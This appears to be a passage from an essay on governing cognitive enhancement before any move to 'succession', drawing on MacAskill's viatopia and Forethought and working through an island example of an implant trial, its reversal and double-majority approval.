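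MacAskill's idea of viatopia builds on John Rawls's primary goods, which are things people want whatever their other goals. A society's equivalents might include scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill also wants people to be better at reflecting on their values and a wide range of futures to remain possible. He lists intelligence among the primary goods for individuals, so a reversible improvement in memory might fit well in a viatopia, but uploading everyone would rule out too many futures.

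His list is provisional, and parts of it could conflict. He wants society to keep its options open, but he also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. This partly answers Hanson, because a temporary limit on enhancement would end unless people renewed it.

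But temporary power can become permanent. Forethought describes leaders who secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, and so on. After five rounds they would have been in power for 310 years. The officials who enforce a limit on enhancement should therefore have no part in deciding whether to renew it.

People would also have to decide what happens to a limit if a vote to renew it fails. If the limit lapsed, supporters of enhancement could end it by blocking renewal, but if it continued automatically, it might last forever. It seems reasonable to let limits on reversible upgrades lapse, but to keep limits on irreversible ones in place and guarantee every generation a new vote on them.

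### One upgrade from proposal to reversal

Several of these safeguards could work together. Suppose the island has 1,000 adults, none of them enhanced, and two companies propose an implant that helps people follow very long arguments. Users can switch it off, and surgeons can remove it. Marta, who drives the island's bus, doesn't want one.

At the proposal stage, the companies must explain in ordinary language what the implant changes and who would profit from it. Any islander can suggest a sign that would show the implant has failed. Marta suggests that it has failed if its users can't explain their plans well enough for her to repeat them back correctly. The islanders accept this and agree that it has also failed if support for succession among users of either version differs by more than 20 percentage points from support in a comparison group. They then vote to allow a trial.

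Ninety people volunteer for a trial. A lottery assigns thirty to company A's implant, thirty to company B's, and thirty to a waiting list. Because all ninety volunteered, differences between the groups can't be explained by the kind of person who wants an implant. Nobody may make copies of themselves, and users switch their implants off for one month each year. A panel of unenhanced islanders, also chosen by lot, can pause the trial.

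After ten years, both versions have made people equally good at following long arguments, but their opinions have changed differently.

| Group of 30 | Favoured succession at the start | Favour it after ten years | Favour it with the implant off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 15 | 24 | 16 |
| Company B | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Waiting list | 15 | 16 | Not applicable |

**Reversal.** Support for succession is about 27 points higher among company A's users than among people on the waiting list, so the panel pauses the trial and begins an inquiry. With their implants off, eight of those users stop supporting succession and can't say what had persuaded them. The reasons they wrote down while the implants were on don't persuade company B's users, who can follow arguments just as long. The islanders conclude that company A's implant has probably been pushing people towards succession, and its users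 have it removed.

**Approval.** Company B's implant passes, including Marta's test. To approve it for deliberators, the islanders require a majority of all adults and a majority of unenhanced adults. It wins by 550 to 450 overall, and by 520 to 450 among the unenhanced. The approval lasts twenty years. If the islanders don't renew it, users can keep their implants but can no longer serve as deliberators.

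Marta has had a say in the list of failures, the decision to hold a trial and the approval. She will have a say again when the approval comes up for renewal and when the deliberators present a verdict on succession, which will need the same two majorities. She never has to follow an argument that only someone with an implant could understand.

The scheme could still miss changes, because people on the waiting list would talk to those with implants for ten years. Both groups might drift together, and the table would then show no difference. The scheme is also slow, since testing a hundred upgrades one after another would take at least a thousand years.

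It could not approve scan-and-copy uploading, because nobody can turn an upload back into a living brain. The islanders might still let a dying woman upload herself and keep her vote, as long as her upload didn't serve as a deliberator. But if most of them eventually did the same, uploads would outnumber everyone else, and the island could pass to digital people before the deliberators reached a verdict.
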